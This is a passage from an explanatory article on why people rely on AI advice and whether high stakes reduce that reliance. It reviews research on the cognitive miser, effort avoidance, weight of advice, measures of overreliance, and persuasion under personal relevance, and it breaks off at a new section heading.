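# Mental effort, high stakes and reliance on AI advice

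## What counts as reliance on advice and what counts as high stakes

Reliance on AI advice is the extent to which people let an AI system's answer determine their own. Someone who asks a chatbot in what year a film came out will usually take the answer and move on. The same person, asking whether it is safe to take two medicines together, may read the leaflet, ring a pharmacist or at least consider whether the answer makes sense. A common explanation of the difference concerns mental effort, and it runs as a chain of four claims:

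1. Thinking is costly, and people avoid the cost where they can. Psychologists call a person seen in this way a *cognitive miser*: someone who spends no more mental effort than a task seems to require.
2. Accepting an AI system's answer saves thinking.
3. Higher stakes make thinking worth its cost.
4. People therefore accept AI answers less readily when the stakes are high.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) give a version of this argument in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They write that people weigh the benefit of thinking harder against the effort it takes, and so follow wrong advice less often when it might lead them to send their boss an unprofessional email than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

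Comparing the film with the medicines cannot test the explanation, because the two questions differ in more than their stakes. The medical question is also harder, and most people know less about it, which alone could make them rely on AI advice more rather than less. Raees and Papangelis found that people without expertise rely more heavily on AI advice as a task grows more complex. An experiment has to keep the question the same and change only the stakes. Researchers who have tried this disagree. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people asked for AI advice somewhat less often when they stood to win or lose money. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that people under higher stakes took longer over their decisions but followed wrong advice more. In Johnson's experiment the third claim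 seems to hold and the fourth fails, so it makes sense to test the claims separately.

The first claim rests on a distinction between intuitive thinking, which is fast and nearly effortless, and deliberate thinking, which is slow and takes attention. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the terms System 1 and System 2 for them. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but a little arithmetic shows that it costs five. An AI system can supply a ready, plausible answer in place of the intuitive one, and only deliberate thinking can then show whether that answer is wrong. Deliberation can still end in a mistake, and some people enjoy it more than others do, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

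### The judge-advisor procedure

To tell whether advice changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what that person thought beforehand. Most experiments use the judge-advisor procedure, which psychologists developed to study advice between people. The participant, or "judge", gives a first answer, sees the advice, then gives a final answer. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, apply this framework to AI advisers, but only to systems that offer input and leave the decision to a person.

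The first answer matters because it helps show whether the advice influenced the person. Someone who ends up with the same answer as the AI system may have held it all along, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a first answer, and a few showed the advice together with the question.

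The procedure has a drawback as a test of the effort explanation because it requires judges to form a first answer. Outside the laboratory, people often see an AI answer before they have thought at all, and much of the effort they save comes from never forming a first answer. The procedure measures only how much further effort judges put into weighing the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) suggests that a researcher who looks only at this second step could miss much of the extra effort people make when stakes are high. When wrong answers cost participants money, they spent on average 40% longer on the first answer and only 10% longer considering the advice.

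Reliance in this sense is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and one can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

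### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure reliance by the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone estimates that two cities are 400 km apart, sees the advice "600 km" and changes the estimate to 460 km. The weight of advice is (460 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.3. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, one who moves halfway towards it scores 0.5, and one who adopts it scores 1.

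People usually give advice from others too little weight. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 346 results from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants, most of them on human advice, and found an average weight of 0.39. Their benchmark is 0.5, because two independent estimates often err in opposite directions, and averaging them cancels part of the error. If the true distance in the example is 520 km, the first estimate of 400 km is 120 km off and the advice of 600 km is 80 km off, but their midpoint is only 20 km off. A judge who moves 39% of the way towards the advice ends up at 478 km, which is 42 km off. The benchmark assumes that judge and adviser are about equally good, and advice from a known expert would deserve a weight above 0.5. Yet participants moved only 48% of the way even when the adviser's description suggested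 high quality, compared with 37% for a neutral description and 32% for an unflattering one. Bailey and colleagues also found signs that journals publish high weights more readily than low ones, which would mean the true average is below 0.39.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two possible causes of this underweighting. People may stay too close to the first number they thought of, and they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. Not knowing who is better seems not to be the cause, because participants in an experiment in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* knew how they compared with the adviser and still favoured their own judgment.

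Once people have made their own estimate, keeping it takes no effort, and neither does copying the advice. A cognitive miser might therefore do either, so a low weight of advice can result from close scrutiny of the advice or from none.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that the average can mislead in another way. A mean of 0.3 suggests that everyone moved about a third of the way toward the advice, but it also results if three people in ten adopt the advice completely and seven ignore it. The formula also leaves out the true answer, so a weight of 1 may mean that someone followed excellent advice or badly wrong advice.

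### Following right advice and following wrong advice

Where a question has only two possible answers, nobody can move part of the way, and researchers count cases instead. *Overreliance* is following advice that is wrong. *Underreliance* is rejecting advice that is right. Suppose that a person judges 100 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that is right about 70 of them:

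| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that use only the middle rows, where the person's first answer differs from the system's advice. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after seeing right advice, which here is 12 of 20, or 0.60. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that the person keeps after seeing wrong advice, which here is 7 of 10, or 0.70. A person who used the advice perfectly would score 1 on both.

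Studies differ in how they count the cases in the bottom row. In those 20 cases the person was wrong before the advice appeared, and the advice confirmed the error. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out, so the person overrelies in 3 cases out of 10. An older way of counting, which Raees and Papangelis found in about half of their 22 studies, includes every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice. By that count the same person overrelies in 23 cases out of 30, or 77%. Johnson used both measures. Higher stakes significantly increased overreliance by the older count, but the drop in relative self-reliance narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

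With these ratios it is possible to separate relying less from relying more accurately. Take the person above as A, and add two others who give the same first answers and see the same advice:

| Person | Switches to right advice (of 20) | Switches to wrong advice (of 10) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 69 |
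| B | 6 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 65 |
| C | 14 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 73 |

B has become warier of all advice, good and bad. B switches 7 times, compared with A's 15, and gets fewer answers right. C also switches 15 times but chooses the occasions better, and is the only one of the three to beat the AI system's own score of 70. Many studies report the *switch fraction*, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. A researcher who saw only that figure would conclude that B had grown more careful and that C had not changed.

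The fourth claim in the chain, that people accept AI answers less readily when stakes are high, predicts only B's behaviour, though many who make the argument hope for C's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats the ability to tell right advice from wrong and the general readiness to take advice as separate quantities. Improving that ability always raises accuracy, whereas lower readiness, like B's, helps when the AI system is worse than the person and hurts when it is much better.

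People can score high on relative self-reliance without being able to recognise wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge hotel reviews, chosen so that the AI system was wrong about half of them. Participants who saw advice without explanations kept 71.87% of their right first answers when the advice was wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But participants accepted right advice only 29.59% of the time, about as often as they gave in to wrong advice (about 28%), so they mostly stuck to their first answer whatever the advice was.

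Accuracy can also improve just because people accept more advice from a system that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations increased people's inclination to follow wrong advice about as much as their inclination to follow right advice, so the gain isn't evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

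### Three kinds of stakes

"High stakes" covers at least three things that experimenters can change separately. *Personal stakes* are what the decision-maker gains or loses by being right or wrong, usually money in experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and left their pay unchanged if they declined to answer. Haduong and Smith offered 50 cents for a right answer and, in the higher-pressure condition, deducted 80 cents for a wrong one. Personal stakes come closest to the explanation under test, because the person who does the thinking gains or loses the money. However, these stakes are tiny compared with those of a medical decision, and the effect of a few cents may not grow in proportion to the stakes.

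*Described gravity* is how serious the consequences are in the scenario that participants read. Participants may read that a patient could die, but the patient is fictional and their pay is the same whatever they answer. If the description makes people think harder, it must do so through their concern for others, their imagination or their sense of what the researcher expects. It may also change their answers without making them think harder, for example if they want a human to decide grave matters (a form of algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgment over an algorithm's).

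*Accountability* is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else. Unlike payment for right answers, it rewards answers the person can defend. Following an approved system may be easier to defend than overruling it in one workplace and harder in another, so accountability could push reliance up or down. The direction may depend more on who hears the justification than on effort. Accountability matters especially in research on automation bias, where people use an automated aid's output in place of their own search for information. Haduong and Smith cite a 2023 study by Gazit, Arazy and Hertz in which the pressure of responsibility overrode managers' logical reasoning and made their use of AI advice less appropriate. That study relied on a survey, so its data are managers' own reports of their behaviour rather than direct observations.

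Each kind of stakes can work through a different mechanism, so a result for one does not carry over to the others. Even if payment made people check more, a frightening scenario might have no effect, and a supervisor might make them rely on the system more. Some experiments also change several things at once. Johnson asked participants to diagnose a made-up disease in virtual creatures built of blocks. The higher-stakes group could earn a bonus of £4.50 instead of £1.50, but needed 90% accuracy instead of 75% to be sure of keeping it. They also read that the disease was life-threatening, while the other group read that it was mild. The groups behaved differently, but it is impossible to tell from this design whether the money, the stricter target or the description was responsible.

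## The cognitive miser and the saving of mental effort

The idea that people save mental effort is older than the phrase "cognitive miser". In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued that nobody can compare every option on every relevant point, as economic theory then assumed people did. People must decide with limited time, memory and attention, a condition Simon called *bounded rationality*. He suggested that they look for an option that is good enough and stop when they find it, rather than searching for the best one. He called this *satisficing*.

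Simon was writing about what people are able to do, whereas a cognitive miser could think harder but prefers not to. This difference matters for the effect of high stakes, because a reward may persuade an unwilling person to think harder but cannot give anyone a larger memory.

In the 1970s Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed how often people judge by mental shortcuts, or *heuristics*, such as estimating how common something is from how easily examples come to mind. Social psychologists at the time mostly followed Fritz Heider, who in 1958 had described ordinary people as naive scientists who gather evidence about others and reason about the causes of their behaviour. In their 1984 textbook *Social Cognition*, Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor replaced the naive scientist with the cognitive miser. They usually get credit for the term, though Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making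 and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, trace it to a 1981 work by Taylor alone.

In *Social Cognition evolves*, Fiske and Taylor (2020) look back on the experiments behind the idea of the cognitive miser. In one, observers watched a two-person conversation from different seats and credited the speaker they faced with more influence over it. In another, observers remembered that a woman had made a remark but not which woman. For her doctoral research, Fiske measured how long participants looked at photographs of people behaving in more or less friendly and responsible ways. They looked only briefly at people who seemed mildly pleasant and longer at those whose behaviour was bad or extreme.

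So even the early cognitive miser made an effort selectively, but in response to unusual information rather than a reward. Fiske and Taylor explain that researchers deliberately left motivation out to see how much they could explain without it. The original idea therefore makes no prediction about stakes. The prediction that stakes affect effort came with a later revision, the "motivated tactician", who takes shortcuts or thinks carefully depending on the goal.

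### Counting the steps of a decision

By 2008 psychologists had named so many heuristics that the word had lost much of its meaning. There were separate heuristics for judging products by brand, country of origin and price. In *Heuristics Made Easy*, Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) proposed calling something a heuristic only if it takes less effort than a full decision, and specifying where the saving comes from.

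Their model of a full decision is the *weighted additive rule*. A person scores each option on every relevant piece of information, or *cue*, multiplies each score by the importance of that cue, and adds up the results:

value of an option = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … and so on for every cue

The option with the highest value wins. The rule makes five demands, and Shah and Oppenheimer match each with a way of saving effort:

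1. The person has to identify all the cues. A heuristic can examine fewer.
2. The person has to find each score and keep it in mind. A heuristic can use information that comes to mind easily, or store only "better" or "worse" in place of a figure.
3. The person has to decide how much each cue matters. A heuristic can treat all cues alike.
4. The person has to combine the weighted scores into a total. A heuristic can combine less information, or none.
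5. The person has to compare all the options. A heuristic can leave some out.

People need not choose these savings consciously, and one heuristic may combine several of them.

Suppose someone is choosing between three flats and cares about four things, most of all rent. Each flat gets a score from 0 to 10 on each of the four. Higher is better, so a cheap flat scores high on rent.

| Cue | Weight | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
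|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Commute | 3 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Size | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Quiet | 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 58 | 68 | 65 |

Flat B wins under the full rule. Its total is (4 × 7) + (3 × 8) + (2 × 6) + (1 × 4) = 68.

There are quicker ways to choose. Someone could add up the scores without weighting them, which gives totals of 21, 25 and 28 for flats A, B and C, so they would choose flat C. Someone else could satisfice by taking the first flat that scores at least 4 on everything. Flat A fails on its commute and flat B passes, so they would take flat B without considering flat C. A third person could look only at the rent and take flat A.

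Shah and Oppenheimer recommend comparing such methods by counting elementary steps, such as reading a figure or comparing two options, a technique from earlier work by Payne, Bettman and Johnson. The table below is based on the assumptions that all steps count equally and that the person already knows which four cues matter. The last column adds a fifth method, asking an adviser and following the advice.

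| Step | Full rule | Equal weights | First good enough | Rent only | Follow the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set weights or cutoffs, or find the top cue | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Read scores or advice | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Multiply | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compare | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total steps | 39 | 23 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Choice | B | C | B | A | The adviser's pick |

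The gap widens as the number of options and cues grows. With *a* options and *c* cues, the full rule takes 3*ac* + *c* − 1 steps, and choosing by the most important cue takes *c* + 2*a* − 2 if there is no tie. Choosing among six flats using eight cues therefore takes 151 steps with the full rule, 18 with the most important cue, and still one by following the adviser.

In Shah and Oppenheimer's terms, doing what the adviser says removes all five demands, though they do not list it among their heuristics. The person doesn't have to think of the cues, look up the scores, set the weights, add anything or compare the flats. The closest entries on their list are the expertise heuristic (experts persuade people more than novices do) and the endorsement heuristic (a message is more convincing when a respected organisation backs it). Shah and Oppenheimer classify both as saving effort in only one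 way, by using a cue that comes to mind easily.

Advice saves effort only when people use it in place of their own reasoning. Shah and Oppenheimer argue that giving a cue a lot of weight is not in itself a heuristic. Someone who works through all 39 steps and then also considers an AI system's recommendation has done more work, even if the recommendation determines the choice. Participants in the judge-advisor procedure are in a similar position, because they have to answer before they see the advice. An adviser also cannot know how much a particular person minds a long commute unless that person explains it, which takes effort too.

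Counting steps gives only a rough idea of how much effort people feel, because a step such as multiplying is presumably harder than one such as reading a number. Kool and colleagues also treat the link between the number of steps and felt effort as a proposal that still needs testing.

### Simple rules that predict better

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, dispute that shortcuts generally sacrifice accuracy for ease, as they seem to in the example of the flats, where two of them miss the best flat. They review research in which people or models did better with less information, computation and time.

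This is largely because of where the weights come from. When someone chooses a flat, the weights are their own preferences, so the full rule gives the right answer by definition. To predict which of two shops will still be in business next year, they have to estimate the weights from past cases, because nobody knows how much each cue matters. A formula with four weights and a constant can fit almost any five past cases perfectly, including whatever happened in them by chance, and may then predict the sixth badly. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't fitted to past cases. Complex rules do better when there are many past cases to learn from and the outcome is fairly predictable.

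A person may therefore use a simple rule because it is accurate, with the saved effort as a bonus. The same can be true of following advice. In the earlier hotel review example, person A judged 60 of 100 reviews correctly alone and 69 after considering the AI system's advice. If A had copied the system every time, A would have scored 70 without thinking about any individual review. But copying works there only because the system has a better record than A, and someone who does not know the system's record would be gambling by copying it.

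The effort-reduction framework is compatible with this objection. Shah and Oppenheimer point out that most of the simple rules Gigerenzer's group studies also save effort, for instance by stopping at the first cue that separates two options. But the objection does mean that taking a shortcut doesn't prove someone was avoiding effort or had settled for a worse answer.

### Do people avoid effort for its own sake?

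People may take a shortcut because it is faster or because the longer route gives them more chances to make a mistake. An experiment has to rule out both explanations to show that people avoid mental effort itself. According to Kool and colleagues, psychologists had long assumed that people avoid mental work as they avoid physical work, but nobody had tested this directly.

In their first experiment, 43 people chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a blue or purple number. Participants said whether blue numbers were less than five and whether purple numbers were even. In one deck the colour stayed the same from one trial to the next 90% of the time. In the other it did so only 10% of the time, so people had to switch tasks on most trials, which takes attention. The researchers did not mention this difference. Participants chose the easier deck 68% of the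 time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

The researchers had told participants that the session would last an hour whatever they chose, so participants were not choosing the easier deck to save time. Avoiding mistakes was not the only reason either, because fourteen participants made proportionally more errors on the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people said they had never noticed any difference between the decks, yet they chose the easier one 71% of the time, so it is unlikely that they were trying to please the experimenters.

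The preference also appeared with other kinds of mental work. When 16 people chose between subtraction problems that required carrying a digit and problems that did not, they picked the easier kind 73% of the time. In another experiment, people filled or cleared a grid a few squares at a time and won when it was completely full or completely empty. Sometimes the number of filled squares changed suddenly, so that switching from filling to clearing, or the reverse, became the quickest way to finish. In these cases participants pursued the slower goal 43% of the time, compared with 34% when they met similar grids at the start of a game, where no switch was needed.

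Larger and later studies also found a preference for the easier option. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports that 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time in a similar task. People with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), so people don't avoid effort simply because they find the work too hard. *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* reports a much stronger preference, 87%, when the harder option required people to judge which group had more items.

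A preference of about two to one is well short of always choosing the easier task. In two of the experiments by Kool and colleagues, only 14 of 35 participants showed a statistically reliable preference for less effort when analysed individually, although none showed a reliable preference for more. Participants also had to do the chosen task themselves, so the results support the claim that people prefer to avoid mental effort but do not show how readily they will accept someone else's answer to avoid it.

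### Putting a price on effort

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured the cost of mental effort in dollars. Their participants practised a memory task called the *n*-back, in which letters appear one at a time and the person says whether each matches the letter shown *n* places earlier. The 1-back is easy because people need to remember only the previous letter. In the 4-back, they have to hold four letters in mind and update them each time a new one appears.

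Participants then chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less. The offer for the 1-back began at $1. It rose to $1.50 if the participant chose the harder task and fell to $0.50 if they chose the 1-back. Each later adjustment was half the size of the one before, and after six choices the offer was close to the amount at which the person had no preference between the two tasks. The difference between that amount and $2 is how much the person would give up to avoid the extra effort. Afterwards participants had to do one of the tasks they had chosen, so their choices had real consequences.

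The 25 younger adults (average age 22) gave up an average of $1.02 to do the 1-back instead of the 4-back, and the 25 older adults (average age 75) gave up $1.60. Participants were paid for keeping up their effort, not for correct answers, so mistakes on the 4-back would not have reduced their earnings. Harder levels remained less attractive after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and speed. *Domain-general cognitive motivation* reports the same pattern for understanding speech against background noise, which suggests that the aversion to effort is not limited to memory tasks.

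These prices support a more charitable view of the cognitive miser. A younger adult with average preferences who turns down $2 for the 4-back in favour of $1.50 for the 1-back has chosen sensibly, because avoiding the extra effort is worth more to that person than 50 cents. Psychologists who take this *resource-rational* view hold that people use their limited capacity well when they think only as long as the expected benefit outweighs the effort. In the example of the flats, the full rule leads to a flat worth 10 points more than the one with the lowest rent but takes 31 more steps, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding each step is worth less than about a third of a point.

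The person choosing the flat cannot do this calculation in advance, though. The 10-point gain is known only after all 39 steps, so people have to guess whether more thought will be worth the effort, and a poor guess can leave them thinking too little even by their own standards. The resource-rational view also risks explaining everything, since any lapse can be justified by assuming a strong enough aversion to effort. Measuring that aversion in one set of choices and testing it against another makes the view more testable, and Westbrook and colleagues took a step in this direction. People who demanded less payment for hard memory tasks scored higher on need for cognition, but the measure accounted for only about 10% of the variation in those scores.

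### Is effort unpleasant, and why do some people seek it?

People may avoid mental effort because it feels bad. In *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) tested whether it does by pooling studies that used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task they have just done. The analysis covered 358 tasks, 170 samples and 4,670 people, according to Simply Psychology's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect*. Tasks rated as more effortful were also rated as more frustrating, with a coefficient of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96).

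Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, consider it premature to conclude from this result that effort is inherently aversive. One reason for caution is that harder tasks usually bring more failure as well as more effort, and people may be frustrated by the failure. When Westbrook and colleagues used the same questionnaire, which has a scale from 0 to 21, younger adults' ratings of effort rose from 6.7 for the 1-back to 15.6 for the 6-back. Their frustration rose from 5.9 to 10.8, but their sense of having failed also rose, from 6.3 to 15.2. Ratings like these cannot show how frustrating the effort would have been if everyone had succeeded. The choice experiments are better evidence that people count effort itself against a task, because their designs and analyses did more to separate effort from failure.

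People also do crosswords and sudoku for fun, which seems odd if thinking is unpleasant. Kool and colleagues compare solving a crossword to lifting weights, which is hard work that people do because they value something else about it, such as a sense of achievement. On this account, mental effort is still unpleasant, but other rewards outweigh the unpleasantness.

This reply could make the theory impossible to refute, because one can always suppose a hidden reward when someone chooses the harder task. Kool and colleagues answer that the theory still predicts that people will choose the easier task when the other rewards are equal or very small. In their experiments, people on average did. In the first two experiments, however, 6 of 67 participants seemed to prefer the harder option, choosing the easier one less than about 37% of the time. When the researchers gave each participant eight pairs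 of options in turn, each pair with a different appearance and position, none of 37 participants chose the easier option that rarely. This suggests that the earlier exceptions had often favoured a colour or a side of the screen rather than the harder task.

People differ in how often they choose the harder task. A few participants in the study by Westbrook and colleagues chose the harder memory task every time, even when the difference in pay had become very small. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* reports that most people strongly preferred the easy task, but some chose the difficult one at times, especially when the possible reward increased. How much the difficult task slowed people down helped predict this response to reward. People who seem to like effort may therefore sometimes find the task less effortful than the experimenter assumed.

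### Three causes of the same wrong answer

The psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes three causes of errors such as saying that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs ten cents. Saving effort does not explain all of them, so someone who makes this error may not be a cognitive miser.

The person may not notice that the answer conflicts with the problem. If the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, ten cents too much. But someone who never does this sum has no reason to doubt the answer.

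Another person may notice the conflict but fail to override the first answer. They do the sum, or at least sense that something is wrong, but finding the right price would take more work, and ten cents still feels right.

A third person may lack the knowledge to do better. If the ball costs *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05. Someone who can't set up this equation or find the answer another way can think for an hour without solving the problem. Missing knowledge can also be why a person notices no conflict, since they have to know what a right answer would look like to see that theirs is wrong.

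Now suppose that an AI system answers "ten cents" and all three people accept it. An experimenter would record three identical cases of overreliance, but only the first two people could have avoided the error by thinking harder. Many questions that people ask AI systems put them in a position more like the third person's. Someone without medical training who asks whether two medicines are safe together can't check the reply with a quick sum, and thinking longer will probably not help. They would have to get the knowledge elsewhere, such as from a pharmacist. If high stakes only make people think longer about what they already know, they will do little to reduce overreliance on AI for such questions.

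The first claim in the effort explanation is therefore true in a milder form than the word "miser" suggests. People try to avoid mental effort and will give up some money to do so, but the strength of this aversion varies from person to person, and other rewards can outweigh it. The second claim, that accepting an AI system's answer saves thinking, is true of people who take the answer instead of working one out. Even so, a wrong answer or the acceptance of wrong advice is not enough to infer that the person was saving effort.

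## How high stakes change mental effort

People think harder when more is at stake, so they read a mortgage contract more carefully than a menu. By the early 1990s social psychologists had enough evidence of this to revise the idea of the cognitive miser, who always spends as little mental effort as possible. In an experiment that Ralph Erber and Susan Fiske published in 1984, students read comments about the ability of someone they expected to work with. Some could win a cash prize only if the pair did well together, while others could win it alone. Those who depended on the partner paid more attention to comments that contradicted their first impression.

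Fiske and Taylor replaced the cognitive miser with the motivated tactician, whose effort depends on the goal, which is not always accuracy. Someone who will lose money by being wrong has a reason to want the truth, but someone waiting to hear whether a lump is harmless may put the extra effort into finding reasons to believe good news. High stakes can make people examine an unwelcome answer closely and accept a welcome one with less scrutiny.

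The term describes people who adjust their effort without explaining how they decide when to stop. Psychologists have proposed several more exact accounts.

### Trading effort against accuracy

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued that people know several ways of making a decision and choose the one that best balances likely accuracy against likely effort in the situation. When accuracy becomes more valuable, the balance shifts towards more thorough methods.

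In the example, the full rule took 31 more steps than choosing by rent alone and led to a flat that scored 10 points higher. Suppose the person choosing would pay a penny to avoid each step, or 31p to avoid all the extra steps. If they need the flat for one night and value each point at 2p, the better flat is worth only 20p more to them and the full rule is a waste of effort. If they are signing a lease for a year and value each point at £5, the better flat is worth £50 more, but they would still pay only 31p to avoid the extra steps.

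People have to guess these figures in advance, and Payne, Bettman and Johnson assumed that people base their guesses on what has worked in similar situations. The researchers' computer simulations showed that the best shortcut depends on the problem. Using only the most important cue did well when that cue mattered much more than the others, and weighting all cues equally did well when they mattered about equally.

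On this account, working harder helps mainly when it leads to a better method. Someone who reads the three rents twice works harder than someone who reads them once, but will still take flat A.

### The sufficiency principle

According to Shelly Chaiken's *sufficiency principle*, people think about a question until they are as confident in their answer as they want to be, and they want to be more confident when the question is important. Suppose an AI system's reply leaves someone 80% sure that two medicines are safe together. If they would settle for 75%, they stop there. If the medicines are for their child and they want to be 95% sure, they keep thinking or look for more information. They may also start thinking again if something lowers their confidence, such as a warning on the packet.

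High stakes don't increase mental effort if a person already feels sure enough. If a fluent reply has made someone 98% sure, they see no reason to think further, even about a child's medicines. Effort depends on how sure people feel, which may have little to do with whether they are right. A simple rule such as "experts are usually right" can give them much of the confidence they lack.

Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran tested how a task's importance and trust in a source together affect people's opinions in *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing* (1994). Students read about a new answering machine in a text that supposedly came from either a respected consumer magazine or the sales staff of a discount store. When the students thought their opinion mattered little, they mostly relied on the source. When they thought it mattered a lot, they thought harder and based their opinion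 on the arguments if these were clearly strong or clearly weak. If the arguments were ambiguous, the source still affected their opinion, partly by biasing their thoughts about the machine.

### The expected value of control

Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen put the trade-off into a formula in 2013. Their theory concerns *cognitive control*, the ability to keep one's attention on a goal instead of following habit or impulse. They proposed that the brain estimates what each amount of control would bring, subtracts what it would cost, and chooses the amount with the highest result. In a simplified form:

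value of an effort = (chance of a right answer with that effort × payoff for a right answer) − cost of that effort

Suppose that each minute of thought feels as costly as losing 10 cents, and that thinking improves a person's chance of being right as follows:

| Minutes of thought | Chance of being right | Value if a right answer pays 60 cents | Value if a right answer pays $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
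| 0 | 50% | 30 cents | $1.50 |
| 1 | 70% | 32 cents | $2.00 |
| 2 | 80% | 28 cents | $2.20 |
| 3 | 85% | 21 cents | $2.25 |
| 4 | 87% | 12 cents | $2.21 |

When the pay rises fivefold, from 60 cents to $3, the best amount of time to spend thinking triples, from one minute to three. The chance of a right answer then rises from 70% to 85%.

A larger payoff justifies more effort only if effort improves the chance of getting it. If a person lacks the necessary knowledge and has a 50% chance however long they think, the best amount of effort is zero at any payoff. *A Pavlovian account for paradoxical effects of motivation on controlling response vigour* makes the same point about this kind of theory, which predicts more control when each unit of performance has a larger effect on the outcome.

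An older theory by the psychologist Jack Brehm leads to similar conclusions. As Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) explain in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, it holds that effort depends on how important the outcome is, how difficult the task is and whether people believe they can succeed. They also cite an experiment by Muraven and Slessareva in which participants who believed that their responses would help research into Alzheimer's disease performed significantly better than a control group. Describing high stakes can therefore improve performance even when the stakes are not financial, at least when people think the consequences are real. Participants who read about a fictional patient have less reason to think so.

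### Personal relevance in persuasion

The best-known experiments on stakes and thinking are about persuasion. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students listen to a proposal that all final-year students be required to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. Some students heard that the exam would begin the following year, so they would have to take it, while others heard that it would begin in ten years.

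The researchers also varied the strength of the arguments and their source. Strong arguments used statistics, while weak ones relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author who had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The supposed source was either a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school.

Students' opinions depended mostly on the quality of the arguments when the exam would affect them, and mostly on the source when it would not. This is how a motivated tactician should behave, because the source's expertise is a quick guide to whether a proposal is sensible, while weighing the arguments takes more work.

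In an experiment published in 1979, Petty and Cacioppo found that personal relevance made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive. A 1989 meta-analysis by Blair Johnson and Alice Eagly confirmed the effect for strong arguments but found the effect for weak ones less consistent.

Applied to AI advice, these results predict that high stakes will make people follow the advice more often when the reasons for it are good and less often when they are bad, rather than accept less of it overall. Person C behaved this way in the earlier hotel review example. The effort explanation, by contrast, predicts only person B's general wariness.

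It is uncertain how far the comparison holds. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers wrote the weak arguments to be unconvincing, and students knew enough about exams to see that an anecdote about a friend was a poor argument. But an AI system can give fluent, plausible reasons for a wrong answer about medicines, and a person without medical training may find them as convincing as good ones. Some systems give only an answer, such as "fake", with no argument to weigh. The system's record may then be the best evidence available, so a person who thinks carefully might give the source more weight. The experiments also measured agreement with a policy, which is a matter with no right answer, so they show that people think differently under high stakes but not that they become more accurate.

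### Does paying people improve their answers?

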